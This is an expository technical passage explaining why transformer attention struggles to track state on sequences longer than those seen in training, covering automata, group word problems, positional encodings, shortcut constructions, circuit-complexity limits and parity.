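# Why transformer attention struggles to track state over unseen lengths

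## State tracking, attention and sequence order

State tracking means computing the current state of a system from the whole sequence of updates it has received. In the shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of three cups, swaps pairs of cups, and asks where the ball is. *MET-Bench* (2025), a test for AI models that handle text and images, uses this game. A light switch is a simpler example. Each update either flips the switch or leaves it alone, and the state is whether the light is on. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use the light switch in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, along with a short story in which five friends hold coins and two of them trade.

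Transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A small transformer trained on state-tracking tasks with sequences up to some length is almost perfect on new sequences of that length, but its accuracy drops sharply on longer ones. Staying correct on sequences longer than any seen in training is called length generalisation. For several of these tasks, a transformer that is correct at every length provably exists, so the failure on those tasks is not due to a limit on what transformers can compute. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, is often suspected as the cause because it adds up its inputs without regard to order. This is true of a single attention step, but most transformers in use are sensitive to order.

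### Automata, monoids and groups

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves to a new state on each input symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the rule as

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where σₜ is the symbol that arrives at step t, qₜ₋₁ is the state just before it, and the function δ gives the state just after it. The light switch has two states and two symbols, "flip" and "leave alone".

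One can also study the updates separately from the states. Two updates in a row are equivalent to a single update; for example, flipping a switch twice is the same as leaving it alone. The updates form a monoid, which is a set with an associative way of combining its elements and an identity, an element that changes nothing. Associative means that (ab)c = a(bc), so neighbouring updates can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. This matters for transformers because different stretches of a sequence can be computed in parallel and then combined.

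The word problem for a monoid is to find the single element that a sequence of its elements multiplies out to. Merrill and colleagues add that a solution must handle sequences of any length. Applying the resulting element to a finite system's starting state gives its current state, so tracking the system's state is equivalent to solving a word problem.

A group is a monoid in which every element can be undone. Flipping a switch again undoes the first flip, and swapping two cups again undoes the first swap. But when a program overwrites a variable with x = 2, you can't tell from the new state what x was before, so no later update can restore it in every case. These updates therefore form a monoid but not a group.

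A group or monoid is commutative if combining its elements in any order gives the same result. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, chose one commutative task and one non-commutative task. The commutative task is addition modulo m, which means adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by m. With m = 5, the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0 modulo 5, and any reordering of the list gives the same final 0. With m = 2, the task is parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

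Their other task is the composition of permutations, where each update rearranges a set of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation of five objects as a string of five digits, where the first digit gives the new position of the first object, and so on. Applying 42315, which swaps the first and fourth objects, and then 12534, which cycles the last three, turns ABCDE into DBAEC. Applying them in the opposite order gives EBDAC. Order matters with as few as three objects, as *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) points out.

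These two tasks represent a much wider class of problems. Up to renaming, every finite commutative group is a combination of independent modulo-m counters, and every finite group is a subgroup of some group of permutations. Both tasks also appear in ordinary code. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) matches updates like x = x + 5 to modular addition, and updates that swap two variables to the harder, non-commutative groups. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turns permutation problems into Python sessions that shuffle variables.

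### One attention layer and the order of its inputs

A recurrent model updates its state with the same rule at each step, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ), which is the automaton's rule with vectors in place of states and symbols. A transformer layer computes its output at each position directly from the vectors at all the positions it can attend to, without carrying a state from one position to the next.

The computation goes as follows. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To find the output at some position, it takes the query from that position and compares it with the key at every position j by a dot product, which gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

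wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the number of components in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The output is the weighted average of the values:

y = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, concludes that attention is the only part of the layer that combines information from different positions.

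Now fix the query and put the two formulas together:

y = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The numerator and denominator of y are both sums with one term per position. Position j affects its term only through the pair (kⱼ, vⱼ), and in a first layer without positional information, that pair depends only on the symbol at that position. For a fixed query, shuffling the symbols reorders the terms without changing either sum. So y depends only on the query and the unordered collection of key and value pairs.

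Grouping equal symbols together shows that even more gets lost. Suppose symbol s occurs c(s) times, and write e(s) for the exponential of its score. Then

y = Σₛ c(s)e(s)v(s) / Σₛ c(s)e(s)

Doubling every count doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so y does not change. The output of such a layer therefore depends on the proportions of the symbols, not their totals.

A single attention layer without positional information loses the order of its inputs. This doesn't matter for addition modulo m, since the sum is the same in any order, but the layer also loses the total: the sequences 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 contain the same proportion of ones but have different sums. Tracking permutations does require order. If a ball starts under cup 1, "swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 3, do nothing" moves it to cup 3, while "swap 2 and 3, swap 1 and 2, do nothing" moves it to cup 2. Both sequences contain the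 same updates and end in the same symbol, so the final query is also the same. The layer therefore gives the same answer for both, and at least one is wrong.

For language models that write an answer after a question, *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer without positional information gives the same response to any two questions made of the same tokens, provided the last token also matches. It therefore gives the same answer to "12+34=" and "13+24=", although the sums are 46 and 37. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers also struggle with modular addition, which is commutative, so the difficulty is not limited to tasks where order matters.

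### How the causal mask brings order back

Language models predict the next token from the ones before it, so they use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. With this mask, the sums in the formulas above run only up to the current position. Because of this change, much of the argument no longer holds once there is a second layer.

Irie's example compares the strings "abc" and "bac", both read at the last symbol. In the first layer, the query comes from c and the collection is {a, b, c} for both strings, so the outputs at c are identical. The outputs at the earlier positions differ. The first position attends only to a in "abc" and only to b in "bac". The second position attends to both letters in each string, but its query comes from b in "abc" and from a in "bac". At the last position, the second layer therefore averages over a different collection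 of first-layer outputs for each string.

For example, suppose a has the value 1, the other letters have the value 0, and both layers average everything the mask allows. The first layer produces 1, 1/2, 1/3 for "abc" and 0, 1/2, 1/3 for "bac". The last entries agree because both average the same three letters. The second layer averages each list, so its last entry is 11/18 for "abc" and 5/18 for "bac". Without the mask, every position in both strings averages all three letters, so both layers produce 1/3 everywhere.

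Adding layers does not make a transformer sensitive to order if it has no mask and no positional information. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves by induction over the layers that shuffling the input of such a network only shuffles its outputs in the same way. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes the same limit in terms of the strings a network accepts. If the network accepts a string, it also accepts every reordering of that string. The claim that attention ignores order is therefore true of a single aggregation, and of any stack of unmasked layers without positional information, but not of a deep network with a causal mask.

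*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) compares trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on strings of brackets with a reset symbol, where only the brackets after the last reset have to balance. With the causal mask as the only source of order information, the one-layer model got 45.1% of strings right at trained lengths and 38.9% at longer ones, while the two-layer model got 100% and 99.2%. Adding explicit positions to the one-layer model still left it at 55.8% and 37.9%, so a lack of order information cannot fully explain its errors. In a single layer, the reset symbol's key and value do not depend on the brackets before it, which are the ones it has to cancel.

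Irie's result concerns only what two layers can tell apart, which is a weaker claim than it may sound. In the averaging example with n symbols, swapping the symbols at positions j and j+1 changes the final output by at most 1/(jn). In a string of a thousand symbols, a swap in the middle changes it by at most about two millionths. Exact arithmetic preserves this difference, but a trained network has to detect and amplify it.

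The mask also provides no position information in a string made only of a's, because every position averages copies of the same value and gets the same result in every layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that a network with only a mask cannot decide whether such a string has even length, no matter how many layers it has. However, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that with a start marker in front of the string, the first layer can recover each position's number. For example, if the marker has the value 1 and every other symbol has the value 0, a layer that averages evenly outputs 1/t at position t, and the feedforward network can turn 1/t into t.

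### Positional encodings, and soft and sharp attention

Most transformers do not leave order to the mask. They use a positional encoding, which gives the model information about position directly. Three kinds matter most for state tracking:

- Absolute position embeddings (APE) add a vector for position 1, 2, 3 and so on to the vector of the symbol that stands there. Designers either compute these vectors from sine and cosine waves or let the model learn them.
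- Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The dot product of the two then depends on the symbols and on the distance between them.
- NoPE means no positional encoding at all, so that only the mask is left.

With APE the derivation above still holds, but the items in the unordered collection now carry position labels. "abc" becomes {a at 1, b at 2, c at 3} and "bac" becomes {b at 1, a at 2, c at 3}, so a single layer can tell them apart. However, if an input is longer than any in training, a model with learned position vectors has none for the new positions. Even if a formula supplies those vectors, the later layers have not been trained on them.

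A position encoding can also contain almost the whole answer to a task. To check whether a string of a's has even length, Bhattamishra and colleagues tried an encoding that alternates between +1 and −1, and the model scored 100% at both trained and longer lengths. With the same encoding, the model scored zero when the task was to check whether the length was a multiple of four.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five position-encoding options on ten tasks, in most cases training on lengths up to 20 and testing up to 40. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at trained lengths. At longer lengths, NoPE ranked best overall, while APE and RoPE did poorly. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested nine encodings and found that none was best on every task. Sine-wave vectors extended to longer inputs on one retrieval task, encodings of relative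 distance did so on another, and only NoPE did so on matching brackets nested to any depth.

Soft attention spreads its weight over many positions and averages them, which suits counting, while sharp attention puts nearly all its weight on one position, which suits looking something up. Softmax can approach either, but it always gives every position some weight, so if the top position's lead in score stays fixed, its weight shrinks as more positions are added.

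Theorists often replace softmax with idealised hard attention, and Lin and Barcelo distinguish two versions. Unique hard attention gives all the weight to the leftmost position with the highest score, and averaging hard attention splits it equally among all positions tied for the highest score. For the scores 3, 1, 3, the unique version gives the weights 1, 0, 0 and the averaging version gives 1/2, 0, 1/2, while softmax gives about 0.47, 0.06, 0.47. A transformer with unique hard attention cannot decide whether a string contains more a's than b's, although real transformers learn this task easily.

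### Expressing, learning and generalising

Claims that transformers "can" or "cannot" track state conflate three properties. A transformer can express a task if some setting of its weights solves the task at every length, whether or not training can find that setting. It learns the task if training finds weights that work on new sequences of the trained lengths. It generalises in length if those same weights also work on longer sequences. A proof about whether a transformer can express a task doesn't settle whether it will learn the task or generalise in length. Bhattamishra and colleagues made this point in 2020 about an early impossibility proof for parity, which concerned the architecture's power on very long strings and so did not settle what a trained model would do at practical sizes.

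Some proofs that transformers can track state use a single network for all lengths. Others use a new network for each length, with more layers or a wider feedforward part as the sequences grow. A proof of the second kind gives no reason to expect that a network trained on short sequences already contains a solution for long ones.

To measure learning, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with RoPE on up to 65,536 examples, at input sizes from 8 to 256. To measure length generalisation, they trained 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They counted a task as solved at 90% accuracy after correcting for guessing.

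Transformers can express majority, bracket matching and parity, but training produced a different result for each. They learned majority, which asks whether a string has more ones than zeros, and their solution extended to longer strings. At every size, they also learned to match brackets nested at most four deep, but that solution did not extend to longer strings. They failed to learn parity even on strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. Accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs.

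The parity result depends on the set-up, however. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of length 100 from 19 automata, including parity, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each. During training they supplied the correct state at every position, which gives the model much more information than a single yes-or-no label per string. The accuracy of their parity models dropped sharply on longer strings. Transformers can therefore fail to learn parity in one experiment and fail only at length generalisation in another.

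Altabaa and colleagues also compared their results with seven theories of what transformers can do, and found that predictions of difficulty were much more accurate than predictions of ease. A prediction of ease usually rests on a hand-built construction that training may never find. A prediction of difficulty can also be correct for the wrong reason. Three of the theories rate parity as hard because their idealised models cannot express it, whereas a model's failure to fit 256 short strings points to a problem with optimisation.

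The theory of length generalisation is newer. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), earlier guarantees held only in the limit and did not establish how much training a given task needs. In many cases, the usual remedies for a weak model, more parameters or more training examples, do not determine whether it handles longer inputs.

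## Constructions that track state with few layers

A transformer can track the state of any automaton with one layer per update. Layer 1 computes the state after the first update, layer 2 computes the state after the second, and so on. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence, and they prove that every automaton has one.

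Some shortcuts in this sense are useless, such as a network with few layers that is wide enough to store the answer to every possible sequence. For sequences of 100 bits, that means storing 2¹⁰⁰ answers. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the sequence length T. Their proofs give the weights explicitly, so readers can check which parts of each network depend on T.

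### Doubling: any automaton in log₂ T layers

The most general construction stores updates instead of states. Each position starts with its own update, written as a list of where every state goes. For three cups, 213 swaps what is under cups 1 and 2, while 312 moves what is under cup 1 to cup 3, cup 2 to cup 1, and cup 3 to cup 2.

Each layer has two attention heads. At position t of layer l, one head copies what position t already holds, and the other copies what position t − 2^(l−1) holds, which is one step back in layer 1, two in layer 2 and four in layer 3. The feedforward network then composes the two updates, the earlier one first. Grouping the updates this way doesn't change the result, because composition is associative. A position holds the composition of two updates after the first layer, four after the second and eight after the third.

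The table below follows eight successive swaps through the three layers. The network needs padding positions before the first swap, and in this example they can all hold "do nothing".

| Position | Cups swapped | Own update | After layer 1 (1 back) | After layer 2 (2 back) | After layer 3 (4 back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 213 | 213 | 213 | 213 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 132 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
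| 3 | 1 and 2 | 213 | 231 | 321 | 321 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 213 | 123 | 312 | 312 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | 321 | 231 | 312 | 132 |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | 213 | 312 | 312 | 231 |
| 7 | 2 and 3 | 132 | 312 | 123 | 321 |
| 8 | 2 and 3 | 132 | 123 | 312 | 231 |

After layer 1, position 8 holds 123 because swaps 7 and 8 cancel. Layer 2 fetches 312, the update for swaps 5 and 6, from position 6, so position 8 now holds 312 for swaps 5 to 8. Layer 3 fetches the update for swaps 1 to 4, also 312, from position 4. Applying 312 twice gives 231, so a ball that began under cup 1 ends under cup 2. The other positions are also correct, and the first digits in the last column, read downwards, give the ball's location after each swap: 2, 3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2.

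The head that looks back must attend sharply to the position a fixed distance away. Liu and colleagues represent position t as a point on a circle at the angle πt/T. With T = 8, neighbouring positions are 22.5 degrees apart. The head's weights rotate the keys by the angle corresponding to the fixed distance, so that the query lines up with the key at the right position. The dot product is 1 there and about 0.92 at the neighbouring positions. Large query and key weights magnify this difference enough that softmax puts almost all its weight on the right position.

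When the same network receives sixteen swaps, its three layers combine only swaps 9 to 16 at position 16. To include the first eight, the network needs a fourth layer that looks back eight positions. No head in the eight-swap network looks back more than four positions. Any two swaps in an eight-swap example are at most seven positions apart, so no such example could have required looking back eight.

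The circle causes a second problem. The eight-swap network uses all sixteen points on its circle, eight for the swaps and eight for padding. Position 9 therefore lands on the same point as the first padding position, and the heads cannot distinguish the two. Building a larger circle from the start would fix this, but the network would still be missing a layer.

Liu and colleagues show that no design can manage with fewer layers if each head can attend to only a fixed number of positions. If each position reads one other position per layer, the output after L layers can depend on at most 2^L inputs. Any of the T swaps can change the answer, so L must be at least log₂ T.

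The construction above uses different weights for each T. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal remove this dependence for regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. Their network repeats the same layers, and only the number of repetitions grows, in proportion to log T. They also show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise these languages up to a length that grows with the number of layers.

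### Counters and memories

Heads that average many positions are not bound by the log₂ T limit. Liu and colleagues use such heads to make two one-layer networks, a counter and a memory, and build the rest of their construction from these two.

The counter adds numbers modulo n. Attention spread evenly over positions gives only an average of their values, so the construction uses one padding position of value 0 to recover the total. At position t, the padding gets as much attention as 2T − t ordinary positions, so the weights always divide the total by 2T. With T = 8, five ones give 5/16 regardless of t.

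The feedforward network then looks up the total in a table. Four of its units form a bump that is 1 near a particular total and 0 near all the others. The network needs one bump for each total that can occur, which takes up to 4nT units. A longer sequence can produce a total that isn't in the table. If the feedforward network could use a periodic function such as a sine, it would not need the table.

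The memory stores the latest value written and ignores irrelevant symbols. Its attention score for position j is

c · j/T if position j contains a write

c · (j/T − 1) if position j contains an irrelevant symbol

Suppose T = 8, with writes at positions 2 and 5 and irrelevant symbols elsewhere. At position 8, the head gives the writes scores of 0.25c and 0.625c, and gives no irrelevant symbol a score above 0. It therefore copies the value from position 5. The scores of two writes in neighbouring positions differ by only c/T, so c has to grow roughly as T log T to keep the attention sharp. The penalty for irrelevant symbols does not grow with input length, so a long enough run of them can overcome it.

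### Three cups as two counters

Two counters are enough to track permutations of three cups if the second counter uses the result of the first. This works even though the order of the permutations matters and a single counter's total doesn't depend on order.

If the cups are numbered 1, 2 and 3, swapping cups i and j moves the ball from cup x to cup i + j − x modulo 3, where 0 means cup 3. For example, swapping cups 2 and 3 moves a ball under cup 2 to cup 5 − 2 = 3. A ball under cup 1 stays there, because 5 − 1 = 4, which is 1 modulo 3.

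Each swap reverses the sign of everything before it. After the eight swaps in the table, a ball that started under cup 1 is at

5 − 5 + 3 − 4 + 3 − 3 + 5 − 3 + 1 = 2

where the numbers are the sums i + j, from the last swap back to the first, followed by the starting cup. This agrees with the doubling network.

A transformer can do this in four layers. The first counts swaps modulo 2 to find whether the number so far is odd or even. The second gives each swap's number a plus or minus sign accordingly. The third adds the signed numbers modulo 3, and the fourth reverses the sign of the result if the number of swaps is odd. When every update is a swap, the first layer adds no information beyond the position number, but it is needed when some updates leave the cups alone.

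The result depends on the order of the inputs even though neither counter does, because the sign of each swap depends on how many swaps came before it. So attention's adding up its inputs without regard to order does not stop a network with a few layers from tracking permutations.

Four layers are enough for the two-counter network at any T, though its counters still have to get wider as T grows. Doubling takes three layers for eight swaps and four for sixteen, so the two-counter network has fewer layers only on sequences of more than sixteen swaps.

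### The Krohn-Rhodes decomposition

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite automaton can be broken down in a similar way, somewhat as a whole number can be factored into primes. The parts are resettable memories and simple groups, which are groups that cannot be broken down further. They form a cascade in which the first part reads the input symbols and each later part reads a symbol computed from the input and the current states of the parts before it. In the cup example, the modulo-2 counter is the first part and the modulo-3 counter reads the signed numbers.

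An automaton is solvable if all the groups in its decomposition can be built up from commutative ones. The only groups the cascade then needs are modulo-p counters, with p prime. Liu and colleagues list many solvable groups, including the groups of all permutations of up to four objects and every group with an odd number of elements. The only group with fewer than 120 elements that is not solvable is A₅, which consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

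Liu and colleagues turn the cascade into a transformer in three stages:

- They build solvable groups from counters, one commutative piece at a time. Many groups work like the three cups, where one counter changes the signs of another's inputs. Others, such as the quaternion group, which has eight elements, need several copies of one counter and a second counter that rearranges the copies.
- They add memories to handle updates that cannot be undone. In each part of the cascade, an update either permutes the states or sends all of them to a single state. A memory finds the latest update of the second kind, which works as a reset, and fetches the group's running product at that point. The network cancels this from the current running product, which leaves the effect of the updates since the reset. This is like subtracting two running totals to find the sum of what lies between them.
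- They connect the parts. Feedforward networks compute the symbols that each part reads, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, keep the earlier results available.

For an automaton with |Q| states, the network has at most 3|Q|² log₂|Q| + 7|Q| layers, regardless of T. For three states, this general bound is about 64 layers, although the cups need only four. With 64 layers, doubling could handle sequences of 2⁶⁴ updates, so the constant-depth result matters mainly in theory for automata with complicated decompositions.

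Krohn and Rhodes also guarantee only that a decomposition exists. Someone, or some training procedure, still has to find it.

### A bounded line in two layers

For some automata, attention allows a much shorter solution than the general theorem does. Liu and colleagues consider a walker on a line of positions 0 to S. Each symbol moves the walker one step left or right, unless a wall at either end blocks it. The running total of the steps does not give the walker's position, because it includes the blocked steps.

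Suppose the line runs from 0 to 3 and the walker starts at 0. The moves are four steps right, one left, two right and one left.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | right | right | right | right | left | right | right | left |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| True position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Finding the position after step 8 means going back through the running totals until S + 1 = 4 different values have appeared. These are 4, 5, 3 and 2, and the search ends at step 2. The highest value, 5, last occurs at step 7, and the lowest, 2, at step 2. Liu and colleagues prove that the walker is always at a wall after the later of these two steps. It is at the right wall if that step has the highest total, and at the left wall if it has the lowest. Here the later step is step 7, which has the highest total, so the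 walker was at the right wall, position 3. The total has since fallen by 1, which puts the walker at 2.

The first attention layer computes the running totals. The second has 2S + 1 heads, one for each difference from −S to S, and each head finds the latest step whose total differs from the current one by that amount. A feedforward network then identifies the wall and adds the difference. Two attention layers are enough for any line or sequence length, but a longer line needs a deeper or much wider feedforward network to find the right wall.

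Trained models show signs of the same method. In a four-layer model trained on a line of nine positions, Liu and colleagues found that some first-layer heads spread their attention evenly, as computing a running total requires, and some last-layer heads concentrated on moments when the walker was at a wall. They did not show that the rest of the network follows the construction.

### What has to grow with the length

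Some part of every one of these networks depends on T:

| Construction | Layers | Feedforward width | Largest weights | Needed for a longer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | log₂ T, rounded up | independent of T | about T√(log T) | another layer each time T doubles, with a new attention distance |
| Counter modulo n | 1 | 4nT | about 4nT | table entries for larger totals |
| Memory | 1 | independent of T | about T log T | sharper attention, over longer distances |
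| Solvable cascade | set by the automaton | proportional to T | about T log T | whatever its counters and memories need |
| Bounded line | 2 | proportional to T | polynomial in T | larger totals and longer distances |

All of these constructions also need numerical precision of about log T bits to distinguish neighbouring positions and totals. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes the growing weights in the doubling construction to its fixed-size position code. More positions must fit into the same space, so the gaps between them shrink. The paper's own construction uses a longer position code instead, which allows lower precision.

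The number of layers therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a solution will work at longer lengths. A counter needs one layer at any length, but it fails if its table is too small. All of these proofs fix T before choosing the weights, so the network for length 40 may not work at length 128.

### Length tests against a recurrent network

Liu and colleagues tested this on parity and on brackets of two types nested at most four deep. They trained transformers on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128, in steps of 8, averaging over about 25 runs. They compared the transformers with a single-layer LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

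| Model | Lengths not seen in training |
|---|---|
| LSTM | perfect on both tasks |
| Standard transformer | accuracy drops sharply |
| Transformer trained with shifted positions | much better, but not perfect |
| Transformer without positional encoding | better, but not perfect |
| Transformer that writes out each state | no improvement |
| Transformer that writes out each state and favours recent positions | perfect on both tasks |

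The parity models had eight layers, enough for doubling to cover 256 symbols, and a counter needs only one, so a shortage of layers does not explain the drop. But training on 40 symbols creates no pressure to learn a head that attends 64 positions back, or a table entry for a total of 60.

Liu and colleagues shifted the positions to test whether unfamiliar codes for positions beyond 40 were one cause of the errors on longer sequences. They added a random number between 0 and 400 to all the position numbers in each training batch, which covered every position that occurred in the tests. Accuracy on longer sequences rose a lot, so unfamiliar position codes were a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Even with the shift, two symbols in a training sequence are never more than 39 apart, and the sequence never contains more than 40 ones.

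Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect. Longer inputs then have no unfamiliar position codes, but they still involve larger totals and longer distances than those in training.

The form of the encoding also mattered. On the nine-position line, models with sine-wave encodings and models with an encoding proportional to the position number did about equally well at length 40, but the sine-wave models did significantly worse at length 80.

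The last two rows of the table are for models that use a scratchpad. In the training sequence, each bit is followed by a state, which records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. At test time the model generates these states itself, one at a time. Like a recurrent model, it needs only the latest state and the next bit to compute the next state.

The scratchpad alone did not help, because the model can ignore the written states and compute the answer from all the inputs as before. Liu and colleagues therefore combined it with a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of distant positions. The transformer then learned the step-by-step rule and, like the LSTM, was perfectly accurate at every length they tested. They did not expect a recency bias to help without the scratchpad, since parity depends equally on every bit. The combined method is slower because the model has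 to produce the states one at a time.

These results fit the constructions well, since the same architecture fails or succeeds at longer lengths depending on whether it learns a solution with parts that depend on T. The experiments do not show which shortcut the failing models used, but Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on parity also fell for 40-bit strings with an unusual number of ones, which is a further sign of a counter.

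### The limit at five objects

The constant-depth construction covers only solvable automata. The smallest automaton it leaves out has five states, and its updates are even permutations of those states. Doubling still works for non-solvable automata, but it needs more layers as the sequence grows. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate these automata unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

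Both classes are defined by circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the input:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and can have any number of inputs.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Their gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and have at most two inputs.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and about log T bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most of its operations combine a few short numbers, which small circuits can do. The exceptions are attention's sums over all positions, which majority gates can compute in fixed depth.

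David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His proof uses permutations to imitate logic gates. To compute "X and Y", it uses two permutations, a and b, that do not commute. The sequence applies a if X is true, applies b if Y is true, then undoes a if X is true and undoes b if Y is true. If X is false, only b and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If Y is false, a cancels in the same way. The objects end up rearranged only when X and Y are both true.

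With five objects, one can choose a and b so that the leftover permutation can serve as an input to the next gate, at any depth. Each level makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. With three cups, two different swaps leave a rotation, but rotations commute, so the next level returns every cup to its place. In every solvable group, the leftover permutation likewise becomes the identity after a fixed number of levels.

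Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still treats this as a conjecture. The paper also shows that if the conjecture is true, the problem is hard for random sequences of permutations, not just for specially chosen ones.

This limit cannot explain why transformers fail on longer sequences in parity, modular addition, the three cups and the bounded line, because a fixed number of layers is enough for all four tasks. All four are in TC⁰. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses parity as an example of a function that TC⁰ circuits can compute because they have majority gates.

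Like the early impossibility proof for parity, the theorem applies only as T grows without bound. The longest length test has 128 symbols, so seven layers of doubling are enough even for five objects.

The results at trained lengths show how little the limit affects short sequences. In the runs on 100 updates by Liu and colleagues, these were the smallest numbers of layers with which the best model exceeded 99%:

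| Task | Solvable | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | yes | 2 |
| Symmetries of a square | yes | 3 |
| Permutations of three objects | yes | 5 |
| Quaternion group | yes | 6 |
| Even permutations of four objects | yes | 10 |
| All permutations of four objects | yes | 13 |
| Even permutations of five objects | no | 7 |
| All permutations of five objects | no | 13 |

The group of even permutations of five objects took fewer layers to learn than the group of even permutations of four, although only the second group is solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the larger group gives the model more informative labels in training. Other results in the table partly agree with the constructions. The quaternion group and the symmetries of a square both have eight elements, but the quaternion group needs the more complicated construction and took twice as many layers to learn.

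*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about length generalisation. It surveys several results on which regular languages transformers can express, including the one for solvable languages. For each class of languages these results describe, transformers generalise in length on some languages outside the class and fail to on some inside it.

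## Parity: a task where order does not matter

Parity does not depend on the order of the bits, so an attention layer loses nothing by ignoring that order. The counter from the last section solves parity in one layer, given a large enough table. Yet trained transformers get parity wrong on longer strings, and in some experiments they do not learn it at all. This suggests that adding up inputs without regard to order is not the main obstacle to state tracking, since parity would then be one of the easiest tasks for a transformer.

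### Reading odd or even from an average

The simplest approach spreads attention evenly. If the value is 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, the layer outputs k/n for a string of n bits with k ones. The feedforward network then has to turn that number into "odd" or "even".

With n = 10, the possible averages are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the correct answer changes at every step, so the network has to switch its answer ten times between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000, it has to switch 1,000 times, and neighbouring averages are only 0.001 apart.

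A network that computes parity correctly for ten bits won't automatically do so for a thousand. An average of 0.3 means three ones in ten bits, which is odd, but 300 ones in a thousand bits, which is even. The output must therefore depend on n as well as k/n. It must also switch between odd and even more times as k/n goes from 0 to 1 when n is larger.

A feedforward network of fixed size can't do this. Suppose it has one hidden layer of h ReLU units, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the network's input is a single number, its graph has at most h bends, and so at most h + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the boundary between "odd" and "even" only once, but parity of n bits needs n crossings. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) uses this limit to show that a one-layer transformer without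 positional encoding cannot compute parity once n is greater than h + 1. The paper's experiments use eight hidden units, which are too few for ten or more bits.

Majority is a good comparison because the attention layer can supply the same number, k/n, but the answer changes only once, at one half, for every length. Zhu and Chiang calculate what fraction of a bounded region of weight settings solves each task on every string of length n. For majority, the fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n), because the threshold has to fit between two neighboring values of k/n, which get closer together as n grows. For parity, the fraction is zero beyond h + 1 bits. When they trained the model on majority with up to 51 bits, it still got 82.6% of strings right at ten times that length. Both tasks lose the same information in aggregation, so aggregation can't explain why parity is so much harder.

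A periodic readout would remove much of the difficulty, since cos(πk) is +1 for every even k and −1 for every odd k. Huang and Li (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that a two-layer network with two sine units can add numbers modulo p at every length. A ReLU network's width, by contrast, must grow in proportion to the length, and no single ReLU network can fit two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. But if attention supplies k/n instead of k, the frequency of the sine wave has to grow with n.

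### Why one layer is not enough

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity at every length, even with extra heads and positional encodings that depend on the input length n.

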